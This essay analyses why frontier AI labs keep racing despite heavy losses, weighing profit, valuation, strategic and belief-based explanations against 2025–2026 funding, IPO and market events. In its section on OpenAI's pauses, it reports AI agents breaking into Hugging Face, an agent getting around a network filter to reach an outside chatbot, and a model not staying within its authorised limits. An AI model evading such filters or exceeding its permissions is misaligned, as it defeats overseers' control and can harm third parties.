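The cynical answer is that individuals stay at AI labs for the same reason that firms can stay in a race they expect to lose. An OpenAI researcher who thinks AI will probably destroy the world can't prevent that by quitting, and if she stays, she earns a six- or seven-figure salary until then. She can gain even while the lab loses money, because OpenAI pays her whether or not it makes a profit.

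Yudkowsky and Soares think belief in transformative AI explains part of the spending, but they give more weight to ordinary human failings. One is getting used to terrible odds. Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, so Amodei accepts odds at least 10,000 times worse for a much larger disaster. Another failing is optimism about an untested plan, like that of a contractor who has never built a bridge but guesses there is only a 20% chance of delays.

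Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that some of the leaders feel what they say. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief or horror in the remark, and suspect it was a way to sound visionary and relaxed when talk of danger could attract attention and tens of millions of dollars.

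Finally, they argue that people who took the danger seriously in 2015 didn't start AI companies, so the founders were people who could convince themselves that it would be fine. They are also suspicious of the argument that China will build AGI first, because OpenAI's founders didn't give that reason at the start.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that much of this is guesswork about what other people were thinking, although they knew many of those involved. Their account also depends on their own view that the danger is overwhelming. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and a careful lab could halve it, then Amodei's decision to build is at least arguable. They best explain why fear didn't stop anyone, but fear alone doesn't explain why someone would want to build AGI.

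### Removing the limits on profit

OpenAI's early structure was the strongest evidence for the belief view, and OpenAI has since dismantled much of it. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of that year.

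A cap matters to investors who expect most of their return from an unlikely, enormous success. The earlier bet of $50 billion on a 5% chance of $2 trillion had an expected return of $100 billion. A tenfold cap would limit the payoff to $500 billion and reduce the expected return to $25 billion, half of the stake. A hundredfold cap would not change the expected return.

Altman told staff in May 2025 that capped profits had made sense when it looked as though one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. OpenAI completed its move away from capped profits that October, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general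 that the directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety.

The Foundation loses most from the change in the future that believers expect. Suppose the old caps allowed investors $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the caps and now gets $260 billion. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion and now gets $2.6 trillion, plus any extra shares it earns under a separate agreement. In this example, the Foundation is worse off once OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. Someone who thought AGI was near and cared only about spreading its benefits should have strongly opposed the change.

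Someone who thought that OpenAI had to build AGI first might have accepted the conversion, because a profit cap is no use to a lab that runs out of money and leaves the field to less careful rivals. The conversion therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders had stopped believing in AGI or never believed in it, but it does show that their investors wanted profit enough to make billions of dollars depend on the change.

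### Conviction that attracts capital

Founders who believe in transformative AI and founders who only claim to believe in it act alike for most of a lab's life. Both talk about AGI, raise money, buy compute and try to release better models than their rivals. Talk of AGI sells shares, so both may say the same things about it.

The two motives also support each other inside a company. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that Anthropic succeeds commercially because it aims to build safe AI, since businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, Anthropic rarely has to choose between the two. A former employee quoted in The Washington Post, as summarised by The Week, says many staff think it's responsible for the firm to acquire more power because they believe it's building AI to benefit humanity. Staff who think this way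 will welcome growth they might otherwise resist.

Conviction doesn't always help a company raise money, though. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation. thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If the mission were only a sales pitch, Anthropic would have little reason to tone it down for the people buying its shares. The offering still priced above its planned range, so any discount was small enough for Anthropic to accept.

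Moran reports that on the day of the listing, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, Amodei said his aim was a better AI industry, whether or not Anthropic came out ahead. That is easy to say on such a day. Refusing an offer, giving away stock or going without equity is stronger evidence of a founder's motives because it costs more. By that standard, several founders probably do care about something besides money, but those acts cost their investors little.

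A founder who wants AGI for its own sake raises money to build it, much as Marx's weaver sells cloth to buy bread, and could stop once it exists. The investors want to sell AGI for more than it cost. One lab can serve both purposes as long as the investors expect a return. If they stopped expecting one, the believers would want to continue but would have to find people willing to fund AGI without a return, as OpenAI tried to do when it was a charity.

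## Whether the race follows the money

Investors became warier of AI in the autumn of 2026, so we can start to check whether labs keep racing when money is harder to get. The five views also predict different behavior when a lab nears profit, when caution would reduce its revenue, and when a developer has no profit-seeking investors.

| View | Money becomes scarcer | A lab nears profit | Caution would cost revenue | No profit-seeking investors |
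|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later profit | Cuts the projects with the lowest expected return | Lets revenue outgrow the training budget | Delays only if a failure would cost more | Stays out of the race |
| Rising valuations | Cuts once spending stops raising the share price | Spends the profit on growth | Delays if a scandal would hurt the share price | Stays out, having no shares to sell |
| Surplus capital | Cuts when investors move to other outlets | Reinvests, and outside money keeps coming | No clear prediction | Can't afford the frontier for long |
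| Strategic position | Cuts only if its rivals do | Reinvests until its lead is safe | Delays only with a lead, or if rivals delay too | Races if a government wants the position |
| Belief in transformative AI | Protects training and cuts everything else first | Puts every spare dollar into training | Delays if its leaders fear the model more than a rival's | Races while the money lasts |

Few supporters of these views have made predictions this specific, so the table goes a little beyond their arguments, and a defender could adjust several cells. There are also only a handful of frontier labs.

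### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October 2026. On 5 November it fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, leaving it nearly 12% below the record, according to Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 9% that day and AMD's fell 17%.

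The immediate cause was the Democrats' win in the midterm elections, because several of the new governors wanted to pause data-centre construction. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. But interest rates had been rising since late summer, and investors were already nervous. In late October, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together lost $900 billion of market value in one day after publishing their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

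OpenAI was raising money at the time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that it set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By 6 November it had received $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion. Two investors quoted in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* put its original target valuation at $1.5 trillion. Dina's (2026) *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* reports that OpenAI was still trying to close the round in early December and had given investors more time.

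Despite the setback, the new price was 47% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. OpenAI also wasn't about to run out of cash. It began 2026 with roughly $25 billion. Adding the $122 billion and the $11 billion, then subtracting a year's burn of $45 billion, leaves about $113 billion, or nearly three years of spending at the rate it plans for 2027. This estimate is generous because investors often pay large commitments in instalments.

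### Did any lab cut back?

No frontier lab seems to have announced a cut to its training or compute plans by early December. OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of the year. Dina reports that the company's expected cash burn for 2026 was about 80% higher than it had forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion.

OpenAI's plans for 2027 also show no sign of restraint. Its forecasts of revenue and cash burn imply spending of roughly $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If revenue doubled in 2027 instead of tripling, OpenAI would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion at the same level of spending. A company that had taken the autumn as a warning would probably have planned a smaller increase, but OpenAI was showing these forecasts to people it wanted money from, so it had reason to make its growth look impressive.

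Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives met the day after the elections to discuss lowering their expectations for computing capacity in 2027, because new governors in Texas, Georgia and Ohio might restrict data centres. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, conceded that some projects might be late, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres amid outcry*. If OpenAI builds less in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether it lacked money or permits.

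The large technology companies barely changed their plans either. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expected 2026 capital spending of $720 billion to $745 billion in July and $720 billion to $740 billion in late October. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because suppliers had delivered capacity late. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). But all four companies gave these figures before the worst of the fall, so their next results, in early 2027, will be the first to show how they responded.

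Some of the companies that finance the labs did pull back, and Nvidia did so before the market fell. It had offered to guarantee up to $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, but in August it reduced the initial guarantee to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Smaller companies that rent out AI chips fared worse. Elon Musk said debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. Musk was overstating the problem, and he competes with some of these companies, but the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt did reach a record in early November.

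### Which views the market fall helps

The valuation view seems to predict that labs slow down when share prices fall, but the predicted effect is tiny for a fall the size of the autumn's. OpenAI's existing owners gain from a $40 billion training run if it adds more than 2.9% to a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or more than 3.2% to one of $1.25 trillion. If the valuation fell to $300 billion, the run would have to add 13%, and the owners might well want to cancel it. The autumn therefore didn't test this view properly.

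The surplus-capital view predicts that money will leave for other outlets. Some did, as investors moved into bonds and lenders avoided weak borrowers. But Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of shares and Alphabet $85 billion, and Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November. Together with OpenAI's $11 billion, that is almost $300 billion of new share sales, planned or complete. Capital became more expensive and investors more selective, but there was still plenty of capital. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply, although his own company was struggling to finish its round (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

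It matters more that investors treated the two independent labs differently. Both tell a story about AGI, so investors drawn only by that story should have been about equally keen on both. Instead they bought more Anthropic shares than it had planned to sell, at a price above the planned range, while OpenAI lowered its price and still struggled to sell its shares. One investor in both told the Financial Times that they don't deserve to be "within 20 per cent of one another", as Dina reports. The difference supports the view that investors want later profit, because OpenAI was losing far more money.

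The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic's shares trade on an exchange, so a buyer can sell them the next day, while OpenAI's investors may have to wait for a listing that the company has postponed to the first half of 2027. Second, OpenAI's investors paid at least as much per dollar of revenue as Anthropic's did. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's price was 31 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, against 22 times for Anthropic at the offering. If OpenAI's revenue were 40% higher, as it might be under Anthropic's accounting method, the multiple would also be 22. OpenAI's investors either expect its losses to end or plan to sell before the losses matter.

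Alphabet and Meta kept spending despite negative free cash flow and unhappy shareholders, which gives the position view some support. Alphabet has an obvious business to defend in search. Business Standard reports that growth in its search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, partly because users read summaries by its Gemini model instead of clicking on links. Google's own AI is hurting the business that funds it, but Google may reasonably prefer that to losing the same searches to ChatGPT.

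The belief view predicts that a lab short of money would cut its products before its training, but no lab has been short enough to have to choose. We would learn much more if OpenAI failed to raise money for a year and had to choose between its next big training run and the free version of ChatGPT. A cut might be hard to see, however. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's compute target rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, but critics quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* point out that some of its spending commitments aren't binding. OpenAI could quietly drop part of the plan, so its actual spending will be better evidence than its targets.

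### Anthropic near profit

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. If its leaders had mainly wanted to keep making a profit, they could have held costs down in the third quarter. Instead, costs excluding share-based pay and donations rose by about 54% between the two quarters, while revenue rose by 47%.

The biggest reason was that Anthropic bought expensive short-term compute because customers wanted more than it could supply. Most of its compute goes to research, according to the Tom's Hardware analysis, so it could presumably have served more customers by moving some chips away from research. Instead it paid extra for more chips, which is a small sign that it protects its research even when that research costs it a profit.

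Anthropic's pace didn't slow either. It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Its prospectus says it expects compute and infrastructure costs to keep rising in dollar terms and to remain its largest operating expense, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). It also expected to have more money to spend, with about $79.4 billion coming from the listing.

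Unfortunately, nearly every view predicts this. If labs are racing for later profit, they will eventually let their training budgets level off and collect the proceeds, but not necessarily while sales are growing 47% a quarter. Anthropic seems to have earned back a year of research costs in about six months. A company that cares only about money should invest more at that rate of return, just as a believer would.

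OpenAI is harder to explain by profit. Its 2025 research looked unlikely to pay for itself within a year, yet the company plans to spend much more. Its backers might still expect a large payoff much later, or expect its models to earn more once it has a stronger hold on its customers. But a low return on past research doesn't seem to have made OpenAI spend less, which fits the position and belief views better.

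Slower sales growth would help to separate these motives at Anthropic. If revenue growth fell to 10% a quarter, sales would rise by about 46% a year. If Anthropic still multiplied its research budget by four or five each year, the spending would be hard to explain by expected profit, unless the company could show that a much better model was about to bring in new customers. If it levelled off its spending, that would count against belief as the motive.

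Anthropic can cancel its contract with SpaceX from 2027, so its decision will give an earlier hint about its motives. Keeping the SpaceX capacity through a slow year would be a choice, whereas most of its other large contracts bind it whatever it wants. This would still be evidence from only one decision by one company.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place before it develops more dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

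Suppose a lab's safeguards will be ready three months late. If the lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can wait and still be three months ahead. If the two are level, waiting puts it three months behind. Under the old promise it would wait in both cases, but under the new policy it might go ahead when the two are level.

The position view predicts this change almost exactly. So does the belief that careful people must build AGI first, because someone who holds it will think that pausing gives the lead to a more dangerous lab. A company that only wanted money would also have been glad to drop a promise that could stop it from selling its best models. The decision fits three of the five views, so it supports none of them strongly. But it counts against a simple version of the belief view, in which leaders who fear AI will stop when their own safeguards aren't ready.

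In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. According to Moran, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. The news agency ANI listed his three proposals: outside evaluators working inside the labs, industry coordination on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first alone. Altman agreed that the labs needed to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

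Labs have commercial reasons to want a coordinated slowdown. In the simplest all-pay contest, labs that race expect to gain nothing, but each would make a large profit if all of them could commit to spending little. A slowdown also tends to protect whoever is ahead, and by September Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. But Anthropic's enormous compute commitments give it a reason not to want one, because it has to pay for most of that capacity even if the industry agrees to train less. It could use the spare capacity to serve customers, but it might not find enough of them.

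Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay came out. The essay called for everyone to slow down together, so the launch wasn't hypocritical, but it does mean that Anthropic gave up very little by publishing the essay.

According to Hindustan Times, Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He didn't mention an exception for times when a rival is close behind, so the promise is hard to reconcile with the February policy.

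A promise like this has some value, because breaking it would embarrass a company that sells itself as trustworthy, and Anthropic's shareholders can't force its founders to break it. But the promise also helped reassure customers and regulators when politicians were turning against AI, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether the company has waited "as long as is necessary".

### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release

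OpenAI gave up more, at least nominally. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Less than a week later, it began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

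On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. At the end of the month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

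These were not disguised cost cuts. They came before the Nasdaq's October record, when money was still easy to get, and OpenAI's overall spending sped up in the same half-year.

But a company that cared only about its share price could have made the same decisions. Suppose releasing GPT-6.1 Astra on time would have earned OpenAI an extra $1 billion, and a serious incident would have taken 1% off a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or $12.5 billion. Its owners should then prefer a delay if it would prevent an incident that had more than an 8% chance of happening. OpenAI had reason to think the chance was higher, because its agents had already caused two incidents in three months. Another incident would also have come at a very bad time, since Bloomberg reported the day after news of the shelving broke that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion.

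Business customers, too, are unlikely to want an AI agent that ignores its limits. For them a safety failure is a product defect, so a lab could delay an unsafe model for commercial reasons, as a carmaker delays a car with faulty brakes.

In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If a chief executive who sees no need for a general slowdown will still postpone a release, a postponement is weak evidence that a lab's leaders fear AI.

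The labs also had a political reason to look careful. On the night of the midterm elections, Altman wrote that the need for people to keep control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to Gil in *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*. Two days later, OpenAI promised to pay the full electricity costs of its future data centres. OpenAI said it had been working on those promises for months, which may be true, but the election results had also given it more reason not to delay them.

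The evidence on caution amounts to about half a dozen decisions by three companies in eight months, and OpenAI's were all responses to its own models misbehaving. It shows that a lab will delay when it would lose little by waiting or when an incident would do it serious harm. It doesn't show what a lab does when waiting would mean losing the lead. To learn that, we would need to see a lab hold back a model that works well and has caused no scandal, while a rival releases a better one, and lose customers as a result.

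OpenAI's paused training offers a smaller, earlier test. According to the Associated Press, the company said it would resume only once it was confident in its extra safeguards. The pause will look sincere if OpenAI first publishes evidence that the safeguards work, but the position view will look more plausible if training restarts the week after a rival's big release without new evidence.

### DeepSeek and its new investors

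DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap models startled American investors in early 2025, once looked like the best counterexample to explanations based on profit. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he ran. DeepSeek gave its models away and published its methods. Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but American restrictions on advanced chips.

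A lab funded this way can't be chasing a higher valuation, since it isn't selling shares, but it could still expect a profit. DeepSeek charged for access to its models, and in 2025 it published figures suggesting that its revenue would be more than six times the cost of serving its users if they all paid full price, though it said its actual revenue was much lower. A hedge fund that puts its trading profits into a new industry is also a fairly good example of surplus capital finding an outlet.

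DeepSeek may not have been fully racing, though. In Gan's model, labs that publish everything immediately have no lead to protect, so they slow down to the coordinated pace. DeepSeek published much of what it learned and stayed a little behind the leaders, which is cheaper than staying ahead.

In October 2026, DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). That is about a tenth of what OpenAI raised in March, but far more than even a very successful hedge fund could comfortably give away. If the round closes, DeepSeek will have moved, as OpenAI did, from one patient source of money to many investors who want a return.

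### Groups that dropped out

Other groups ran out of money earlier. In 2022 EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, built an open model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), using chips that CoreWeave provided. It has since worked mostly on understanding models and building smaller ones, partly because other developers had begun to release large open models. Also in 2022, more than a thousand researchers built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. It had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and its computing grant was worth around €3 million. The BLOOM project never attempted a rival to GPT-4, which followed within a year and cost an estimated $100 million.

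Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, stopped building its own large models in 2024 after Google hired its founders. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a well-funded start-up.

These cases are a reason not to infer a lab's motive for entering the race from its current funding. Imagine ten labs whose founders all want AGI for its own sake. Five will take money from profit-seeking investors and five won't. Then the cost of a competitive model rises from $10 million to $1 billion, and the five that refused investors drop out. Every lab still at the frontier now has investors who want a profit. Their money determined which labs could stay in the race, but no founder entered it for profit.

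The real history is messier than this, and three labs that dropped out are a small sample. EleutherAI also had less reason to continue, and Character.AI had ordinary commercial ambitions. But the pattern of costs is clear enough, and it makes the founders' motives a poor guide to how a surviving lab behaves.

### State money

Governments could pay for frontier models without wanting a profit. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute tried to build them for a while, and its Falcon model with 180 billion parameters was among the best open models when it came out in 2023. The institute's later models have been much smaller. Switzerland's Apertus was never meant to be a frontier model.

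Gulf money now often reaches frontier AI through American companies. CNA reports that the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX took part in OpenAI's November funding round. Nairametrics reports that Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI in February and expected to end up with SpaceX shares. The governments may want a return, a friendly supplier of AI, or both, but they bought shares like any other investor, so the labs face much the same expectations from them.

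Chinese labs are harder to classify. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, took money from private investors and several city governments in 2025. A city that wants local jobs and prestige may accept a lower return than a venture capital fund would, but outsiders can't tell how much lower.

None of these cases shows a state paying to keep a lab at the frontier the way the Soviet Union paid for its nuclear programme. A government lab that sold no shares, matched the best commercial models and sped up whenever commercial labs did would be strong evidence for the position view, because it would be racing with no prospect of profit.

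If DeepSeek's funding round closes, it will provide a smaller, earlier test of whether the race follows the money. The lab would have the same founder, Liang, and much the same staff, but it would also have investors who expect their money back. If it stops giving its models away and raises its prices within a year or two, the investors are the most likely reason, although rising training costs could also lead it to do so.

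## What losses show about profit-based explanations

The people who run a lab and the people who fund it can want different things, and we learn different things about each from a loss. For example, if DeepSeek raises its prices because its new investors want a return, its founder's motives won't explain the change.

### What a loss rules out

Losses are strong evidence against only one of the three readings of "profit drives the race", that labs race because racing is already profitable. To test it, we have to compare a lab's result with what it would have earned by holding back. Without its research, OpenAI would have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025 instead of $20.9 billion, so it wasn't racing for that year's profit.

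A company's overall profit or loss can be a misleading guide to whether racing pays, which depends on how the company would do if it didn't race. Suppose a company earns $100 billion from advertising, spends $30 billion on AI and gets $10 billion back that year. It is very profitable overall, but racing has cost it $20 billion. Another company might lose $1 billion by racing and $10 billion by stopping, because it can't cancel its compute contracts. Racing is the better financial choice for that company, even though it makes a loss.

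The idea that labs race because it pays now is hard to defend even for profitable labs. Anthropic would probably have made much more in its one profitable quarter if it had stopped all research, since few customers would have left within three months. A lab that cared only about the current quarter would never train a new model. Past profits can fund the race, but a lab's reason for racing has to be something it expects in the future.

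Large early losses count against the view that AI labs race for immediate profit, but they do little to separate the other explanations. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to immediate profit, 40% to later profit and 40% to belief in AGI. She thinks such losses would be 5% likely if the labs wanted immediate profit, and 80% likely on either of the other views. After seeing the losses, she should give immediate profit about 1.5% and the other two about 49% each. The losses don't favor belief in AGI over later profit, because she thought them equally likely on both views.

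Losses don't rule out the other two readings, but expected profit depends on beliefs that outsiders can't see, and the accumulation reading explains little about why any particular lab hurries.

### Can expected profit explain any loss?

Someone can explain any loss, whether $10 billion or $50 billion, by assuming that the lab's backers expect a return larger than the loss. No loss could then show that the explanation is wrong. Mises Wire, which publishes free-market commentary, makes a related complaint that OpenAI's date for profitability keeps moving towards 2030.

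Blume and Easley (2007) discuss a formal version of this problem in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of research on whether markets weed out irrational firms and investors. They point out that if economists assume only that investors act sensibly on their own beliefs, whatever those are, the assumption puts no restrictions on asset prices. For example, if a claim pays $1 if OpenAI becomes hugely profitable and nothing otherwise, a price of 5 cents fits investors who think the chance is about 5%, and 60 cents fits those who think it is about 60%.

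Attitudes to risk let the explanation fit even more behaviour. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximise profit" can't guide a firm that doesn't know the outcomes of its choices. Suppose a lab can release a product that will certainly earn $1 billion, or attempt a training run with a 5% chance of earning $40 billion. The training run earns twice as much on average but has a 95% chance of earning nothing. Alchian thought it made no sense to ask which of two such options maximises profit. An analyst who can assume any beliefs and any appetite for risk on the lab's part can explain almost any spending as a search for profit.

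A large enough expected profit can justify any loss, but so can belief in a valuable enough AGI or fear of a threatening enough rival. Explanations based on profit, belief or fear can therefore be tested only when evidence other than the spending itself shows what people expected.

Forecasts fixed in advance are the most direct evidence, but they have to include how soon success is expected. Two backers might each pay $50 billion for a five-year attempt that they both give a 10% chance of creating a $1 trillion business. One thinks the business has a 50% chance of being possible and that, if it is, each attempt has a 20% chance of working. The other thinks it has only a 12.5% chance of being possible but that, if it is, each attempt has an 80% chance of working.

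The first attempt fails. The patient backer now estimates that the next attempt has about a 9% chance of success, so spending another $50 billion still has an expected payoff of $89 billion. The impatient backer's estimate drops to about 2%, and she stops. If every attempt fails, the patient backer will fund five over 25 years before his estimate falls just below the 5% he needs to keep investing. Both want only profit, and both started with the same odds. An outsider who knew only those odds couldn't tell whether the patient backer was still investing for profit after 20 years, but one who had seen his full forecast could.

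In mid-2025, OpenAI forecast that it would make a profit in 2030, which at least gives a date to check. The company has already lost more than it forecast, but that alone could mean that it found better opportunities and spent more on them. The case for profit-based explanations would be much weaker if 2030 passed without a profit, OpenAI moved the date to 2035, and the same backers invested again with no new reason to expect one.

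Another test of whether labs are racing for profit is how they react to a higher cost of capital. An expected $100 billion in ten years is worth about $61 billion today to investors who want 5% a year, but only about $39 billion to investors who want 10%. A $50 billion project with that payoff is therefore worth doing at 5% but not at 10%. A lab that wants AGI for its own sake has no such reason to cancel, but it would still have to if it couldn't borrow the money. Cuts to distant projects are therefore more informative when the lab still has plenty of cash.

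Backers who want profit should stop funding a lab once they expect to lose money on the next payment, however much they have already spent. A founder who privately gives up on profit and carries on must want something else. This is the clearest test of profit-based explanations but the hardest to observe, because it requires evidence of expectations that doesn't come from the spending, such as internal forecasts or the prices at which insiders sell their shares.

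### Two founders who need the same money

Suppose two founders each need $10 billion to train a competitive model. One wants to get rich, and the other wants to build AGI and doesn't care about money. Both go to the same investors, who will fund a founder only if they expect at least $15 billion back. The first plans to sell a coding assistant, which the investors expect to return $20 billion. The second plans to give her model away, which they expect to return $2 billion. The investors fund only the first, so the founder who wants money stays at the frontier.

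Now suppose the founders swap plans. The AGI founder sells the coding assistant to pay for her next model, and the other founder, who has poor judgement, gives his away in the hope of selling advertising later. This time only the AGI founder gets the money. The frontier lab now has a leader who doesn't care about profit, but it sells the same product as before.

In both cases, the investors' demand for a return determines which lab survives and what it sells. This selection argument doesn't depend on what the founders want, and it can work even without investors who want a return. Suppose two funds with $10 billion each back labs because they like the founders. One triples its money and the other loses everything. The next generation of labs has to go to the fund with $30 billion, which happened to like the founders of labs that made money. Returns have then shaped the race even though nobody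 was pursuing them.

Alchian argued in his paper that the economy selects firms by realised profit, and that "those who suffer losses disappear" whatever they were trying to do. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later, although none of them chose it for the petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any driver changing route.

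Frontier labs need compute, or the money to buy it, to keep racing. S&P Global (2026) reports that AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding, and that the very large rounds go to a small group of labs. If investors came to prefer small, specialised models, fewer labs could stay at the frontier, even if every founder still wanted AGI.

Asking founders about their motives may not show whether profit explains the race. Alchian imagined a case in which wages rise and every employer truthfully says he hasn't changed his workforce. Firms that use less labour still have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, every lab leader could honestly deny racing for money even if the only labs left were those that investors expected to be profitable.

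According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), the two political theorists argue that when a social position is tightly constrained, its constraints can explain what people in it do better than their psychology can. The chief executive of an independent lab is a fair example, since anyone in the job must keep raising money or stop competing at the frontier.

But selection can only act on the firms that people start. Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of firm appears from the chance that it survives. Suppose believers start 16 labs and money-minded founders start four, and investors back a quarter of the believers' labs and three-quarters of the others. The frontier then has four labs run by believers and three run by money-minded founders. Investors backed the money-minded founders at three times the rate, but believers still run most of the frontier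 labs because they started four times as many.

Market selection needn't favour people who think only of profit. *Profit Maximization and The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Radner and Dutta, 1997) presents a model in which an entrepreneur who maximises the expected value of dividends is certain to fail eventually. Blume and Easley explain that this owner keeps only a limited reserve in the firm, which a long enough run of bad luck will exhaust. Firms run in other ways can attract investors and have a chance of surviving forever. A founder who would always rather train another model than pay a dividend may therefore last longer, provided the firm's business is profitable on average.

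### Have the labs escaped Alchian's test?

OpenAI survived its 2025 losses, and investors gave it $122 billion a few months later. A critic can fairly object that the selection argument reaches Alchian's conclusion without his premise, because he assumed that firms need realised profits to survive, and loss-making labs have survived without them.

*Unicorns, Cheshire cats, and the new dilemmas of entrepreneurial finance* (2019) describes the same gap in other industries. Established firms must make a profit to survive, while start-ups with venture capital can run huge losses for years as long as their investors are happy. Both compete for the same customers, so market selection can remove the profitable firm.

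The selection argument can survive the objection if it no longer relies on realised profit. Blume and Easley distinguish two ways losses could remove a firm. The firm may use up its retained earnings, or investors may refuse it more money. A lab that has never had retained earnings faces only the second danger, which depends on what investors expect. Investors therefore select the labs that convince them, whether with good models and growing sales or with a good story about AGI.

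That is a much weaker filter than Alchian's. It doesn't imply that the surviving labs are efficient or will ever make money. Fortune (2026) argues that the wrong kind of funding can also distort a company's strategy. Investors who want fast growth but will wait for profit push a young company towards the largest and most obvious markets, where rich incumbents also want to invest. On this account, their patience leads to larger losses and fiercer competition.

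A lack of realised profit may still eventually limit what investors can fund. Blume and Easley note that when a firm relies on investors with mistaken expectations, its survival depends on whether they still have money to invest. If they keep losing money, they will eventually have none left. But they may not run out. Where investors can't trade on every possible outcome, optimists can push asset prices so high that better-informed investors prefer to spend their money now rather than save it, which may leave the optimists with most of the wealth.

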